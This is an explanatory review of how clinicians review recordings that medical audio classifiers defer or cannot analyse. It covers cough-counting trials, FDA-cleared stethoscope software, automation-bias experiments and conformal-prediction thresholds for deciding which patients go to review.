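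The doctors agreed little, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.137, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On yes-or-no questions like these, that means two doctors gave the same answer about 57% of the time.

At least one pair of doctors agreed on all 24 recordings. Ten pairs and one trio also have identical accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals in the published results. Such matches are very unlikely among independent listeners who are close to guessing. Some doctors may have worked together, or some answer sheets may have been entered twice. Counting each repeated row once leaves the average at about 51%, but the test may have had as few as 24 independent listeners.

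The doctors' certainty scores didn't help to identify mistakes. They centered on about 8 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers, while the model's confidence was between 9 and 10 for both. A review system therefore couldn't have used either score to decide whose answer to accept. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* similarly found no link between therapists' confidence and their accuracy in predicting which patients would stop injuring themselves.

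Han and colleagues also combined the answers by a vote weighted by certainty. The best committee of five or six doctors plus the model got 21 of 24 recordings right (88%), with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 92%. But they found this committee by drawing about 10,000 committees at random and scoring them on the same 24 recordings. Among 10,000 independent committees guessing at random, one or two would be expected to get at least 21 right. Real committees share members, so the comparison is only approximate, but the 88% is weak evidence of how a committee would do on new patients. The voting scheme isn't deferral, because every member judged every recording.

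### What a listener can add when the disease is inaudible

If infected and healthy people sound the same, listening cannot change the probability of disease. A listener may still say "yes" to some recordings and "no" to others, but their sensitivity and specificity will add up to 100%, as the doctors' did on average in the COVID-19 test. This total is below the 122% needed for review to be worthwhile in the earlier cost example.

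A reviewer could still notice that a cough is missing or drowned out by a television, and ask for another recording. They could also use information from outside the recording, such as whether the person has asthma. When tested on COVID-19, the model was wrong about four of the five people with asthma and one of the other 19. The sample is tiny, but the researchers' earlier, larger study also found a sensitivity of only 33% in people with asthma. A clinic could ask patients about asthma and send those who have it for a COVID-19 test, without anyone listening to the recording.

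The best doctor noted a nasal voice, a tired voice, a wheezing cough, strong coughs and long breaths out. All of these have many other causes, so the sound alone was poor evidence.

### Cleaning a noisy recording instead of abstaining

A system can try to remove noise from a recording before anyone listens to it. In *Improving the Robustness and Clinical Applicability of Automatic Respiratory Sound Classification*, Tzeng, Li and colleagues (2025) added hospital noise, such as conversation or a stethoscope rubbing on fabric, to clean lung sounds and trained networks to recover the originals. Seven senior physicians labeled a random quarter of the test sounds from a public collection as normal, crackles, wheezes or both, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

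| Recording | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 23.2% | 72.3% | 2.88 |
| With added noise | 47.6% | 16.8% | 74.6% | 2.32 |
| Noisy, then enhanced | 51.5% | 28.4% | 71.8% | 2.65 |

Enhancement raised sensitivity by nearly 12 percentage points over the noisy version, but only to 28%. Judging from these figures, about 53% of the sounds were normal, so labeling every recording normal would have been more accurate than the physicians were in any condition. The scores may somewhat understate how well the physicians detected abnormal sounds, because a crackle labeled as a wheeze probably counted as a miss.

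It is also odd that the physicians did better on the enhanced recordings than on the originals. The originals may already have contained noise that the network removed. Or the difference may be due to chance, since Tzeng and colleagues report no significance test for the physicians' results.

The classifier did much better than the physicians on this collection, with a sensitivity of about 61% on noisy recordings after the same kind of enhancement. It had an advantage because it was trained on the collection's own labels, while the physicians had to rely on their own idea of what counts as a crackle. Still, the result suggests that a senior doctor may not be able to label a recording that the classifier can't.

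Enhancement is most useful when it makes abstention unnecessary, but it can create new errors. Some of the networks removed high-frequency sound along with the noise, and the classifier then classified abnormal recordings as normal. A reviewer should probably have access to both the original and the enhanced recording. The study didn't test this, and it used a random sample of sounds instead of those on which a classifier had abstained.

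### Accuracy on deferred cases

None of these three listening studies measured accuracy on recordings that a classifier had deferred. *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* proposes sending uncertain voice recordings to clinicians but evaluates only the predictions that the model keeps.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a model that decides whether a wildlife photograph contains an animal and defers about 1% of photographs to a person. Individual volunteers had correctly judged 96.1% of photographs in the general collection. But 198 people recruited online did barely better than guessing on a set of deferred photographs, judging only 58.4% correctly.

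People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. People were correct about 66% of the time on photographs the model got right, but only about 51% of the time on those it got wrong. The researchers had chosen the test photographs so that the model was correct on exactly half of them, whereas it was correct on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. With that mix, people would be correct about 60% of the time, only about two points better than the model. An estimate based on the 96.1% figure would have shown a much larger improvement.

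*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found a similar pattern with chest X-rays. Clinicians were right about 25% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, and their accuracy without AI was also 25%. The paper takes this as evidence that they didn't rely heavily on wrong advice, but it may also mean that these images were too difficult for them.

The cases a model defers can also differ medically from the average case. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that when a model for liver scans deferred 30% of cases, two thirds of the deferred cases had tumors smaller than 5 mL. The equivalent in heart recordings might be faint murmurs.

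A model can miss disease even when a strict rule sends most cases to experts. In a test on images of the digestive tract, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* raised accuracy from 68% to 85% by deferring three quarters of the images, but the model found only 61% of the abnormalities among the images it kept.

### How clinicians respond when a model abstains

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral from old records by replacing the model's answer with one that a person gave independently. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* also simulates how clinicians react to advice. In one version, clinicians accept the advice always for certain patients, such as elderly ones, and 20% of the time for the rest. Neither approach can show whether the abstention itself changes what people do.

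In the photograph experiment, telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the model's uncertain guess was harmful overall. On photographs that the model had got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when people saw the guess without being told that the model had deferred.

Doctors responded less favorably in the closest medical experiment, which used written cases, not audio. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians read the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, and chose treatments for each condition.

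All the clinicians first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, half saw all the model's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the system had identified as potentially harmful. The results below cover only the decisions for which the system had identified such a prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
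|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Some clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The model still showed its predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn attention to those. This could explain why the results differed from those of the photograph experiment, where each image needed only one decision.

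A similar effect would matter in heart screening. If the system's abstention lowered a listener's sensitivity from 80% to 69%, the range of probabilities at which review is worthwhile in the earlier cost example would shrink from 0.05–0.21 to 0.06–0.15.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later misses. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because tired clinicians should also have given more unnecessary treatments. Jabbour and colleagues also chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the true diagnoses, and about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system would have to rely on an uncertainty score, which would hide more correct predictions and might select more difficult cases.

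Experience with clinical decision support tools may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points after a deferral among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Still, letting reviewers practice on deferred cases with known answers before they start would take little effort.

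Clinicians can also give too little weight to good advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Some physicians then received an AI prediction, and others received a dipstick result with the same accuracy. The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. If a dipstick result would raise a doctor's estimate of the chance of infection from 40% to 60%, an equally accurate AI prediction would raise it only to about 52%. Doctors might discount an AI's uncertainty score in the same way, although Park and colleagues found that low scores did reduce trust among members of the public.

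It is less clear how reviewers cope with many flags. The sessions with deferred cases lasted about 20 to 30 minutes, much too short to show what happens after weeks of mostly false alarms. In the COVID-19 test, each doctor spent at least half an hour on 24 recordings, or at least 75 seconds per 20-second sample. Han and colleagues kept the test small to limit the burden. Mou and colleagues cite a decline in radiologists' specificity over a morning, which is a reason to expect some effect, but those radiologists were reading ordinary mammograms, not a stream of flagged ones.

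### Using reviewers' answers to improve the detector

Reviewers' answers can also help the system recognize similar cases later, as NC State planned for cough detectors. In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this and tested it on photographs of skin and microscope images of tissue. The method uses past answers to adjust an existing familiarity score, without retraining the classifier.

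Cases arrive one at a time, and people can review at most 5% of them. The method divides the scores seen so far into a low group and a high group, placing the boundary where the two group averages are best separated. It then requests review of cases just above the boundary, where an unfamiliar image is most likely to be mistaken for a familiar one. If the reviewer's diagnosis is one of the model's classes, the system stores the image's internal representation in a familiar group. Otherwise, it stores the representation in an unfamiliar group.

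For each new case, the method finds the most similar stored example in each group. If these similarities are $S_{\text{in}}$ for the familiar group and $S_{\text{out}}$ for the unfamiliar one, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{final}} = s + 0.08\,\big(S_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{out}} + H\big).$$

If at least one of the similarities is 0.8 or higher, $H$ is 1 when the closest example is familiar and −1 when it is unfamiliar. Otherwise, $H$ is zero. For example, if a new image has a similarity of 0.85 to a confirmed unfamiliar image and 0.60 to a familiar one, its score falls by 0.08 × 1.25, or 0.10.

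With a cutoff that kept 95% of familiar images, the best existing method accepted an average of 72.6% of unfamiliar ones across four image collections. CHILD reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 60.3% and raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819. Nearly all of the improvement at the 95% cutoff came from two collections. On the other two, the share fell by only one or two percentage points.

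Which images were reviewed mattered less than the answers. When images were chosen at random and the same adjustment was applied, the average AUROC was 0.814, and on one collection random choice did better than CHILD's selection. A clinic that tried this on audio could therefore start with a random sample of recordings, which would also give it an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

No doctors took part in the experiment. Ye and colleagues used the correct labels from the image collections as the reviewers' answers, so every answer was right. A wrong answer would distort later scores too, because the method reuses it for every similar case. If the reviewer in the example above had marked the unfamiliar image as familiar, and that image remained the closest match to the new one, the new image's score would rise by about 0.1 or more instead of falling.

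This risk is probably smaller for a cough counter than for a disease classifier. For a disease classifier, a clinic would do better to store laboratory or scan results than listeners' opinions.

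## Products and trials in which people already review the audio

Trials of treatments for chronic cough already depend on people listening to recordings, because coughs per hour is one of the results the trials measure. Some stethoscope software also has a built-in response to recordings it can't analyze, although a clinician is supposed to consider all of its results, not only the doubtful ones.

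### Counting coughs in trials

The VitaloJAK is a wearable monitor made for counting coughs. *Cough sound spectro-temporal analysis and automated detection using Vision Transformers* describes how it works:

1. The patient wears a recorder in a belt pouch for 24 hours, with one microphone on the lapel and another on the upper chest.
2. Software removes most of the silence and most of the sounds that aren't coughs, which leaves about 1.5 hours of audio on average.
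3. Trained analysts listen to the rest, inspect the waveform in audio-editing software, and mark and count every cough.

The FORTITUDE trial protocol, *Multicentre, 2×2 factorial, randomised, open-label trial of neuromodulators and cough control therapy*, uses the same monitor to measure participants' coughs per hour over the whole day, while awake and while asleep.

The filter removes about 94% of the audio. If a trial records 200 patients three times each, it collects 14,400 hours of sound, or about seven years of full-time listening for one person. After filtering, 900 hours remain, which would take between five and six months. The analysts probably need longer, since they have to stop and mark the coughs.

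The software's only automatic decision is to remove audio that it classifies as containing no coughs, and it leaves an analyst to count the coughs in the rest. A slammed door therefore adds to the total only if the software keeps it and the analyst mistakes it for a cough. But nobody listens to the 22.5 hours that the software removed, so any coughs in them are left out of the total.

The share of coughs that the filter keeps is therefore the most important number for this design. *Data reduction for cough studies using distribution of audio frequency content* describes a way to measure it. Three trained counters went through unfiltered 24-hour recordings from 20 patients in 15-minute segments, and the researchers compared their counts with the number of coughs left after filtering. The researchers excluded segments without coughs when testing for lost coughs, but included them when measuring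 how much audio the filter removed. The method is sound but laborious, because the recordings total 480 hours.

Losing the same share of coughs at every visit would do little harm in a trial. Suppose a drug reduces a patient's coughs from 400 a day to 300, a fall of 25%. If the filter keeps 95% of them at both visits, the analysts count 380 and 285, which is still a fall of 25%. But the drug might also make the remaining coughs quieter. If the filter then kept 98% of the coughs before treatment and 90% afterwards, the counts would be 392 and 270, and the drug would appear to have reduced coughing by 31%. A placebo group wouldn't correct this error, because its coughs would be as loud as before.

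The analysts seem to be a smaller source of error. *Data reduction for cough studies* cites earlier studies in several diseases that found excellent agreement between trained counters. In *Establishing a gold standard for manual cough counting*, Smith, Earis and Woodcock (2006) tested whether sound alone is enough. They made simultaneous overnight video and audio recordings of eight patients with chronic cough, and a trained observer counted the coughs in both. The median was 17.8 coughs per hour on video and 17.7 on audio. This is good evidence that a listener doesn't need to see the patient, at least in a quiet laboratory at night. A daytime recording with conversation and traffic would be a harder test.

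### Automatic counters compared with people

A fully automatic monitor would save the remaining 1.5 hours of listening as well. *Nighttime Continuous Contactless Smartphone-Based Cough Monitoring for the Ward* collects validation results for several such monitors:

| Monitor | Test recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LEOSound | Nights of up to 10 hours, 48 people | 98.7% of coughs found, 80.2% specificity |
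| LifeShirt | 109 hours, 8 people | 78.1% of coughs found, 99.6% specificity |
| LR102 | 40 hours, 10 people | 12.5 too few coughs per hour on average |
| PulmoTrack-CC | 4 hours each, 10 people | 26% of coughs found, a median of 100 too few per recording |

LEOSound's result looks best, but its validation study was not peer-reviewed. Its specificity is also hard to interpret without knowing how many other sounds the study counted. If a night contained 100 coughs and 1,000 other sounds, a specificity of 80.2% would mean 198 false alarms, twice the number of coughs LEOSound found. LR102's average error of 12.5 coughs per hour is large compared with the median of about 18 coughs per hour in Smith and colleagues' patients.

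The PulmoTrack-CC figures come from an independent evaluation. *Validation of an ambulatory cough detection and counting application using voluntary cough* (Vizel, Yigla and colleagues, 2010) describes the maker's own test, in which healthy volunteers coughed on purpose while lying down, sitting, walking and climbing stairs, for 25 minutes in total. The software first looked for loud sounds with the pattern of a cough, then checked each one for more specific features. A deliberate cough from a healthy person is probably louder and more regular than many coughs from patients, so the first step could miss patients' coughs. This explanation is a guess, but the 26% is a strong reason to validate a cough counter on patients.

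### Stethoscope software and poor recordings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of this software by finding it "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. It publishes the manufacturer's summary of each application.

Eko Health, which makes digital stethoscopes, sells software that looks for murmurs caused by structural heart disease. In the newest version, EFAST, one classifier checks whether a recording contains heart sounds of sufficient quality, and a second looks for murmurs in the recordings that pass, according to the FDA's published summary (2025). The software can also read an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal, and has a "Poor ECG Signal" output. An earlier version works similarly, according to *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)*, Innolitics' copy of that version's 2022 summary.

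Tyto Care's software analyzes lung sounds that patients or parents can record at home. It has separate programs for crackles, rhonchi and wheezes, and each can report that it was "not able to analyze the recording". The summaries don't list the possible reasons, but they give six seconds as the minimum signal length the programs will process.

| Product | Stated sensitivity and specificity | How often it gave no answer | Recordings left out of the test |
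|---|---|---|---|
| Eko murmur software (2022) | 85.6%, 84.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Eko EFAST (2025) | 83.4%, 86.0% | Not reported | 259 of 2,460, because cardiologists disagreed |
| Eko low ejection fraction tool (2024) | 74.7%, 77.5% | Not reported | 307 of 3,456, because of a poor ECG |
| Tyto crackles software (2024) | 72%, 99% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tyto rhonchi software (2025) | 60%, 99% | Not reported | Not reported |
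| Tyto wheeze software (2026) | 55%, 99% | Not reported | Not reported |

The low ejection fraction tool uses heart sounds and an ECG to find people whose hearts pump too little blood with each beat. Innolitics reports the number of excluded recordings and the accuracy from the application that the FDA cleared in March 2024.

A clinic can't estimate its review workload from these records. Asking for another recording is a minor inconvenience if 2% of home recordings fail the quality check, but if 20% fail, the clinic needs a plan for patients whose second attempt also fails.

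The quality checks also don't address ambiguity, so a clean recording of a borderline murmur passes and gets a label. The closest thing to a warning is EFAST's division of positive results into "High Likelihood" and "Moderate Likelihood". According to the FDA summary, if 25% of all patients had structural heart disease, an estimated 89% of adults with a high-likelihood result and 58% with a moderate one would have it, compared with 65% and 23% of children.

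A moderate result in a child therefore leaves the probability of disease at roughly 25%, about the same as before the test. A clinician should probably treat it as an abstention, even though the software counts it as positive. The summary attributes the lower specificity in children to innocent murmurs that resemble structural ones. Labeling moderate results in children "uncertain" would describe the evidence more accurately, and the clinician could then decide whether an ultrasound scan is worthwhile.

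### Counting the patients without an answer

Leaving out unanswered recordings can make a classifier look more sensitive than it is. Suppose 100 patients with heart disease use a murmur detector. It answers for 90 of them and finds the disease in 81. Its sensitivity is 81/90, or 90%, among the patients who got an answer. But it found only 81 of the 100 sick patients, so its sensitivity is 81% if the unanswered cases count as missed. In general,

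$$\text{sensitivity over all patients} = \text{sensitivity among answered} \times \text{share of sick patients answered}.$$

Counting them as missed is appropriate if the patients go home without a result. If they all get an ultrasound scan that finds the disease, the clinic detects 91 of the 100. The same detector could therefore have a reported sensitivity of 90% in a clinic that finds 81% of its sick patients and in one that finds 91%.

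The test of Eko's low ejection fraction tool left out 8.9% of recordings. If sick patients were as likely as others to have a poor ECG, and the excluded recordings count as missed, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 68% instead of 74.7%.

EFAST's exclusions raise a different problem. Cardiologists had disagreed about those 259 recordings, so they are likely to be the most ambiguous in the collection, and a clinic can't exclude patients whose recordings are ambiguous. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose half of the 259 contained a structural murmur and the software would have labeled half of each group correctly. If all the other recordings counted towards the published results, sensitivity would fall from 83.4% to about 80%, and specificity from 86.0% to about 82%. The software may have done better or worse than that on the excluded recordings. Tyto avoided this problem in its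 crackles and rhonchi tests by using the majority vote of three lung specialists, which gave each recording a label even when they disagreed.

*Automated identification of innocent Still's murmur using a convolutional neural network* (Shekhar, Vanama and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental classifier for Still's murmur, a harmless murmur common in children. The classifier is meant to reduce the number of healthy children who have to see a heart specialist. The paper reports results both with and without the unreadable recordings.

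The software first divides a recording into heartbeats by finding the two main heart sounds. If it can't find them, it labels the recording "potentially pathological", and the doctor proceeds as if there were no software. This happened with 14 of the 120 test recordings. Of these, 13 came from children with pathological murmurs and only one from a child with Still's murmur. The published counts allow three versions of the result:

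| Treatment of the 14 unreadable recordings | Pathological murmurs identified | Still's murmurs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 46 of 47 (97.9%) | 54 of 59 (91.5%) |
| Count them as missed | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 54 of 60 (90.0%) |
| Label them potentially pathological | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 54 of 60 (90.0%) |

Shekhar and colleagues explain that some pathological murmurs last so long that they cover both heart sounds, which prevents the software from separating the beats. The unreadable recordings were therefore not a random sample, and an app that discarded them would report a sensitivity of 97.9% for pathological murmurs while giving no result for 13 of the 60 sick children.

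Referring the unreadable recordings is clearly the better rule in this test, but it would cause more unnecessary referrals in ordinary practice. Half of the test recordings came from sick children, while Still's murmur is about 50 times more common than murmurs from congenital heart disease. At that ratio and the test's failure rates, only about one unreadable recording in five would come from a sick child. This estimate rests on a single unreadable recording of Still's murmur, which was noisy. If recordings from a busy family practice were noisier, more healthy children would be referred to a specialist.

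### A clinician behind every result

None of these products is cleared to make a diagnosis alone. EFAST is for use by a healthcare professional or under one's supervision. The FDA (2026) summary for Tyto's wheeze software states that users need a licensed professional's advice to understand the result. With the newest Tyto stethoscope, people record at home and clinicians review all the recordings, according to its FDA (2026) summary. New software gives feedback on recording quality. The summary calls this feedback reliable but gives no figures for it. It does report that the heart-rate calculation was correct for all 200 test recordings.

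When a clinician already reviews the recordings, an abstention adds little time. However, the clinician still has to review the clear cases, so the software can only help them hear more or decide faster.

How well clinician review protects against errors depends on what the clinician does after the software reports a negative. Tyto's wheeze software misses about 45 of every 100 recordings with a wheeze. Its AUROC of 0.96 suggests that a lower threshold would find many more, but the chosen threshold keeps specificity at 99%. Both the clinician and the patient see the result. A parent who reads "wheeze not suspected" may feel reassured before the clinician has listened, and a clinician who reads it may listen less carefully.

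The clinician may also be less accurate than the software. In the crackles test (FDA, 2024), physicians who weren't lung specialists had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the software. The physicians' repeatability was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. As in the test by Tzeng and colleagues, the software may have had an advantage because specialists' labels served as the correct answers. Still, the gap suggests that review by a non-specialist won't catch all of the software's mistakes.

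### Changing the software after clearance

US rules require a new application if a change to a classifier, such as retraining it or using it with a new stethoscope, could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change is exempt if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorized. All three Tyto programs have such a plan, and each plan covers retraining on more data, changes to audio processing or model settings, and the addition of other FDA-cleared electronic stethoscopes.

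An updated version must pass a test on new recordings. For the rhonchi software, the FDA summary requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 50% for sensitivity and above 97.49% for specificity. Under the wheeze plan, the lower ends are compared with those of the latest released version, currently 43% for sensitivity.

Because this rule uses the lower end of the interval, a less sensitive version can pass if the test is large enough. The current wheeze software has an estimated sensitivity of 55%, but a new version that found 47% of the wheezes in 1,000 recordings would have an interval of about 44% to 50% and would still meet the requirement. Limiting how far the estimated sensitivity can drop would prevent this.

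The plans also differ in how they handle a new stethoscope. For crackles and rhonchi, the updated software must pass separately on recordings from the new stethoscope and from the old one. This rule is sensible, given how badly the lung-sound model of Park and colleagues did on another device. The wheeze plan, authorized two years after the crackles plan, appears to require only that the software pass overall and that results be reported for each stethoscope.

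An overall test could hide a complete failure on the new device. Suppose the software detects 55% of the wheezes in 900 wheeze recordings from the old stethoscope and none in 100 from the new one. Overall sensitivity is 49.5%, with a lower limit of about 46%, so the update passes. Specificity wouldn't reveal the failure, because software that never reports a wheeze has no false positives. The separate results for each device would show the problem, but the published criteria don't make them a condition for release.

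None of the published criteria limits how often an updated version may fail to analyze a recording. The rhonchi software found 60 of the 100 positive recordings in its original test. An update could fail to analyze 20 of those recordings, including 5 that the old version got right, and find 55 of the other 80. If the test excluded the unanalyzed recordings, sensitivity would rise from 60% to 69%, with a lower confidence limit of about 58%, above the required 50%. The update would pass on sensitivity despite detecting rhonchi in five fewer recordings. The published summaries only outline the plans, so the full versions may contain a safeguard. If they don't, the manufacturer could add one by counting unanalyzed positive recordings as missed cases or by limiting the share of recordings that may go unanalyzed.

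## Testing the review workflow before deployment

Published product tests rarely include the share of recordings left without an answer, so a hospital usually can't use them to work out its review workload or its missed cases. It has to test the classifier, the abstention rule and the reviewer together. The order of the tests matters because data used to make one decision can't serve as new data in a later test.

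| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model and separate the data by patient | Accuracy on new patients from the same source | Accuracy with another device or population |
| Test on unfamiliar recordings | How many of the chosen unfamiliar sounds the rule catches | How it handles sounds nobody thought to include |
| Fix the thresholds | Workload and errors on similar patients | Whether either holds when the mix of patients changes |
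| Test at a new site | Whether the system works at that site | Whether it works at the next one |
| Run silently beside normal care | Delays, missing data and workload in live use | Whether patients do better with the system |

### Freezing the model and separating the patients

Freezing the system means that nobody changes the network, the audio processing or the choice of scores once final testing begins. Otherwise developers could keep adjusting the system until it passed by luck. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, a study of abstention in image classifiers, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) chose their settings using validation images and applied them unchanged to two test sets. They disclosed that they had run the first test set once before the freeze, while checking their software.

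Developers should split patients, not recordings, into groups for training, calibration and final testing. In *Explainable Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Recording-Level Classification of Respiratory Audio Signals* (2026), Saky, Arefin and colleagues trained a network to sort 1,211 recordings into four lung conditions and a healthy class. Its accuracy averaged 91% when they split the recordings at random, but was 71% in a run that kept recordings with the same file identifier in the same group.

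The researchers couldn't confirm that each identifier belonged to one person, and the 71% comes from a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the five random-split runs had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A hospital that based its review threshold on the 91% would probably review too few recordings.

The calibration patients may need dividing again. SECURE-AI's distance threshold probably failed because the same coughs built the reference and set the cutoff.

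### Choosing realistic unfamiliar recordings

No test can cover every unfamiliar sound. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) recommend focusing on cases that resemble the training data, because these are harder to detect and more relevant to a hospital. Their examples come from intensive-care records in Amsterdam, but the categories also apply to audio.

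| Source of the test group | Intensive-care example | Possible audio version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients outside fixed criteria | An age group left out of the study | Adults, for a murmur classifier trained on children |
| Patients outside criteria that can change | Patients on a ventilator | Heart recordings made just after exercise |
| A new or rare disease | COVID-19 | A lung disease left out of training |

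Many studies already have suitable test patients in the people their entry criteria excluded. If there are too few, developers can withhold a group from the training data and train a new detector without it. If the detector's score uses the audio classifier's internal representation, they must also retrain the classifier without that group. They should therefore run this test before the freeze and treat the result as evidence about the method, because the final model will be a different one.

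Zadorozhny and colleagues compared six detectors. For COVID-19 patients, the best was a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a set of measurements is in the training data. Its AUROC was above 0.90, compared with above 0.70 for three others. The researchers suspect that flows do worse on images than on tables of measurements, so this ranking may not hold for spectrograms.

The AUROCs from these tests don't show how many patients a fixed cutoff would flag, and the researchers didn't check whether a prediction model was wrong about the unfamiliar patients. An audio team should report the share of each group that the rule flags and the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

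Zadorozhny and colleagues add two checks that take little effort. Developers should count how many recordings of each known disease the detector rejects, because it may mistake a rare class in the training data for something unfamiliar. Clinicians should also examine the cases with the highest scores. With audio, someone might listen to the top 50 and find that the detector was reacting to a click from the microphone.

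The researchers didn't test data from other hospitals or corrupted data, though they describe both as important cases. A later paper, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, addresses some of these cases. It recommends documented stress tests, for example on images with severe metal artefacts, before a system starts to influence care. Equivalent tests for audio would use recordings made with a new stethoscope, in a noisy room, or with a microphone rubbing on clothing, as well as sounds that don't come from the body.

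Developers should report results for each group separately. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, features that helped to detect one collection of images made detection worse on others. An average over ten groups could look good even if the system accepted every recording from the new stethoscope. Developers should also keep at least one group unseen until the final test, because they may otherwise tune the detector to the groups they know.

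### An audit of the patients a system releases

Once the scores are final, the team sets the thresholds on the calibration patients and tests them on other patients. The lung-cancer audit by Li and colleagues is a good example to follow for this step, although it used no audio. The researchers examined two models that predict death within two years, one from clinical data and the other from features of medical scans. They trained both on 420 patients, 60% of whom had died within that time, and applied them to 123 patients from another collection, of whom 28 (23%) had died.

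They randomly divided the 123 patients into groups of 31, 31 and 61. They used the first group to correct the models for the lower death rate, the second to set the conformal threshold, and the third to test the resulting decisions. They repeated the random division 200 times and averaged the results.

The system released patients whose prediction set contained only "no event", flagged those whose set contained only "event", and deferred those whose set contained both labels or neither. Flags and deferrals both counted as review.

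The correction adds a constant $b$ to the logit of each predicted probability:

$$g_b(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b)}}.$$

The researchers chose $b$ so that the average prediction in the first group matched its actual death rate. With $b = -1.6$, for example, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 17%. At an allowed error of 10%, the results were:

| Model and threshold | Patients reviewed | Patients who died that the system released |
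|---|---|---|
| Clinical, uncorrected | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical, separate threshold for each class | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Scan features, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Scan features, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Scan features, separate threshold for each class | 98.0% | 1.9% |

The correction cut the clinical model's review rate by more than half, while conformal coverage fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. In an average test group of 61 patients, the corrected system released about 35, and about five of those died within two years. A hospital that looked only at the review rate and coverage would have missed these deaths and probably approved the change.

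Conformal coverage stayed the same because the errors moved from one group of patients to another. Before the correction, every patient who died had "event" in their prediction set, so all the errors were on survivors. Afterwards, the system released 39% of the patients who died. Those patients make up about 9% of all patients and account for nearly all of the remaining error.

The result also varied widely with the random division. In one division out of 20, the corrected clinical model released at least 77% of the patients who died. A hospital normally runs one pilot, so it could get such a division without knowing it.

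Li and colleagues use the scan model as a negative control because the correction made no difference to it. But even without the correction, the model released 41% of the patients who died, so hospitals should check released patients whether or not they adjust the probabilities.

The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The researchers left out 88 of the original 211 patients because of missing data or short follow-up, and all 200 divisions reused the remaining 123. They also didn't involve any reviewers, so the audit can't show how many of the patients sent for review would have received the right decision.

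### What conformal coverage guarantees for sick patients

The guarantee for sick patients is weak when the disease is rare. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence and $\alpha$ the allowed error. Let $C_1$ be the share of sick patients whose set contains "sick", and $C_0$ the share of healthy patients whose set contains "healthy". Conformal coverage is the weighted average of the two, so

$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; \pi C_1 + (1-\pi)C_0 \;\leq\; \pi C_1 + (1-\pi),$$

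because $C_0$ can't be more than 1. Subtracting $1-\pi$ from both ends and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$C_1 \;\geq\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

For the lung-cancer patients, the method guarantees only 56%, and the corrected clinical model reached 61%. At 5% prevalence and 10% allowed error, the lower bound is negative, so the method guarantees nothing for sick patients. Among 1,000 patients, it may make 100 errors, but only 50 patients are sick, so it could release wrong results for all 50 and still meet its target.

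Lowering the allowed error to 0.5% would guarantee 90% for sick patients at this prevalence. That requires at least 199 calibration patients, and a weak classifier would then defer nearly everyone to human review.

The other solution is a separate threshold for each class, which compares sick patients only with other sick patients. The threshold is again the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (n_1+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, but $n_1$ counts only the sick calibration patients. It exists only if $k \leq n_1$. At 10% allowed error, this requires at least nine sick patients, because eight already give $k = \lceil 8.1\rceil = 9$. With fewer than nine, the method has to put "sick" in every set, so the system can't release anyone. At 5% allowed error, the minimum rises to 19 sick patients.

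The audit's calibration groups of 31 contained about seven deaths on average, and 77% of such groups have fewer than nine. This is a large part of why the class-specific rule sent 96% of patients to review. A hospital needs 55 calibration patients at the audit's prevalence, or about 260 at a prevalence of 5%, to have a more than 90% chance of including at least nine deaths.

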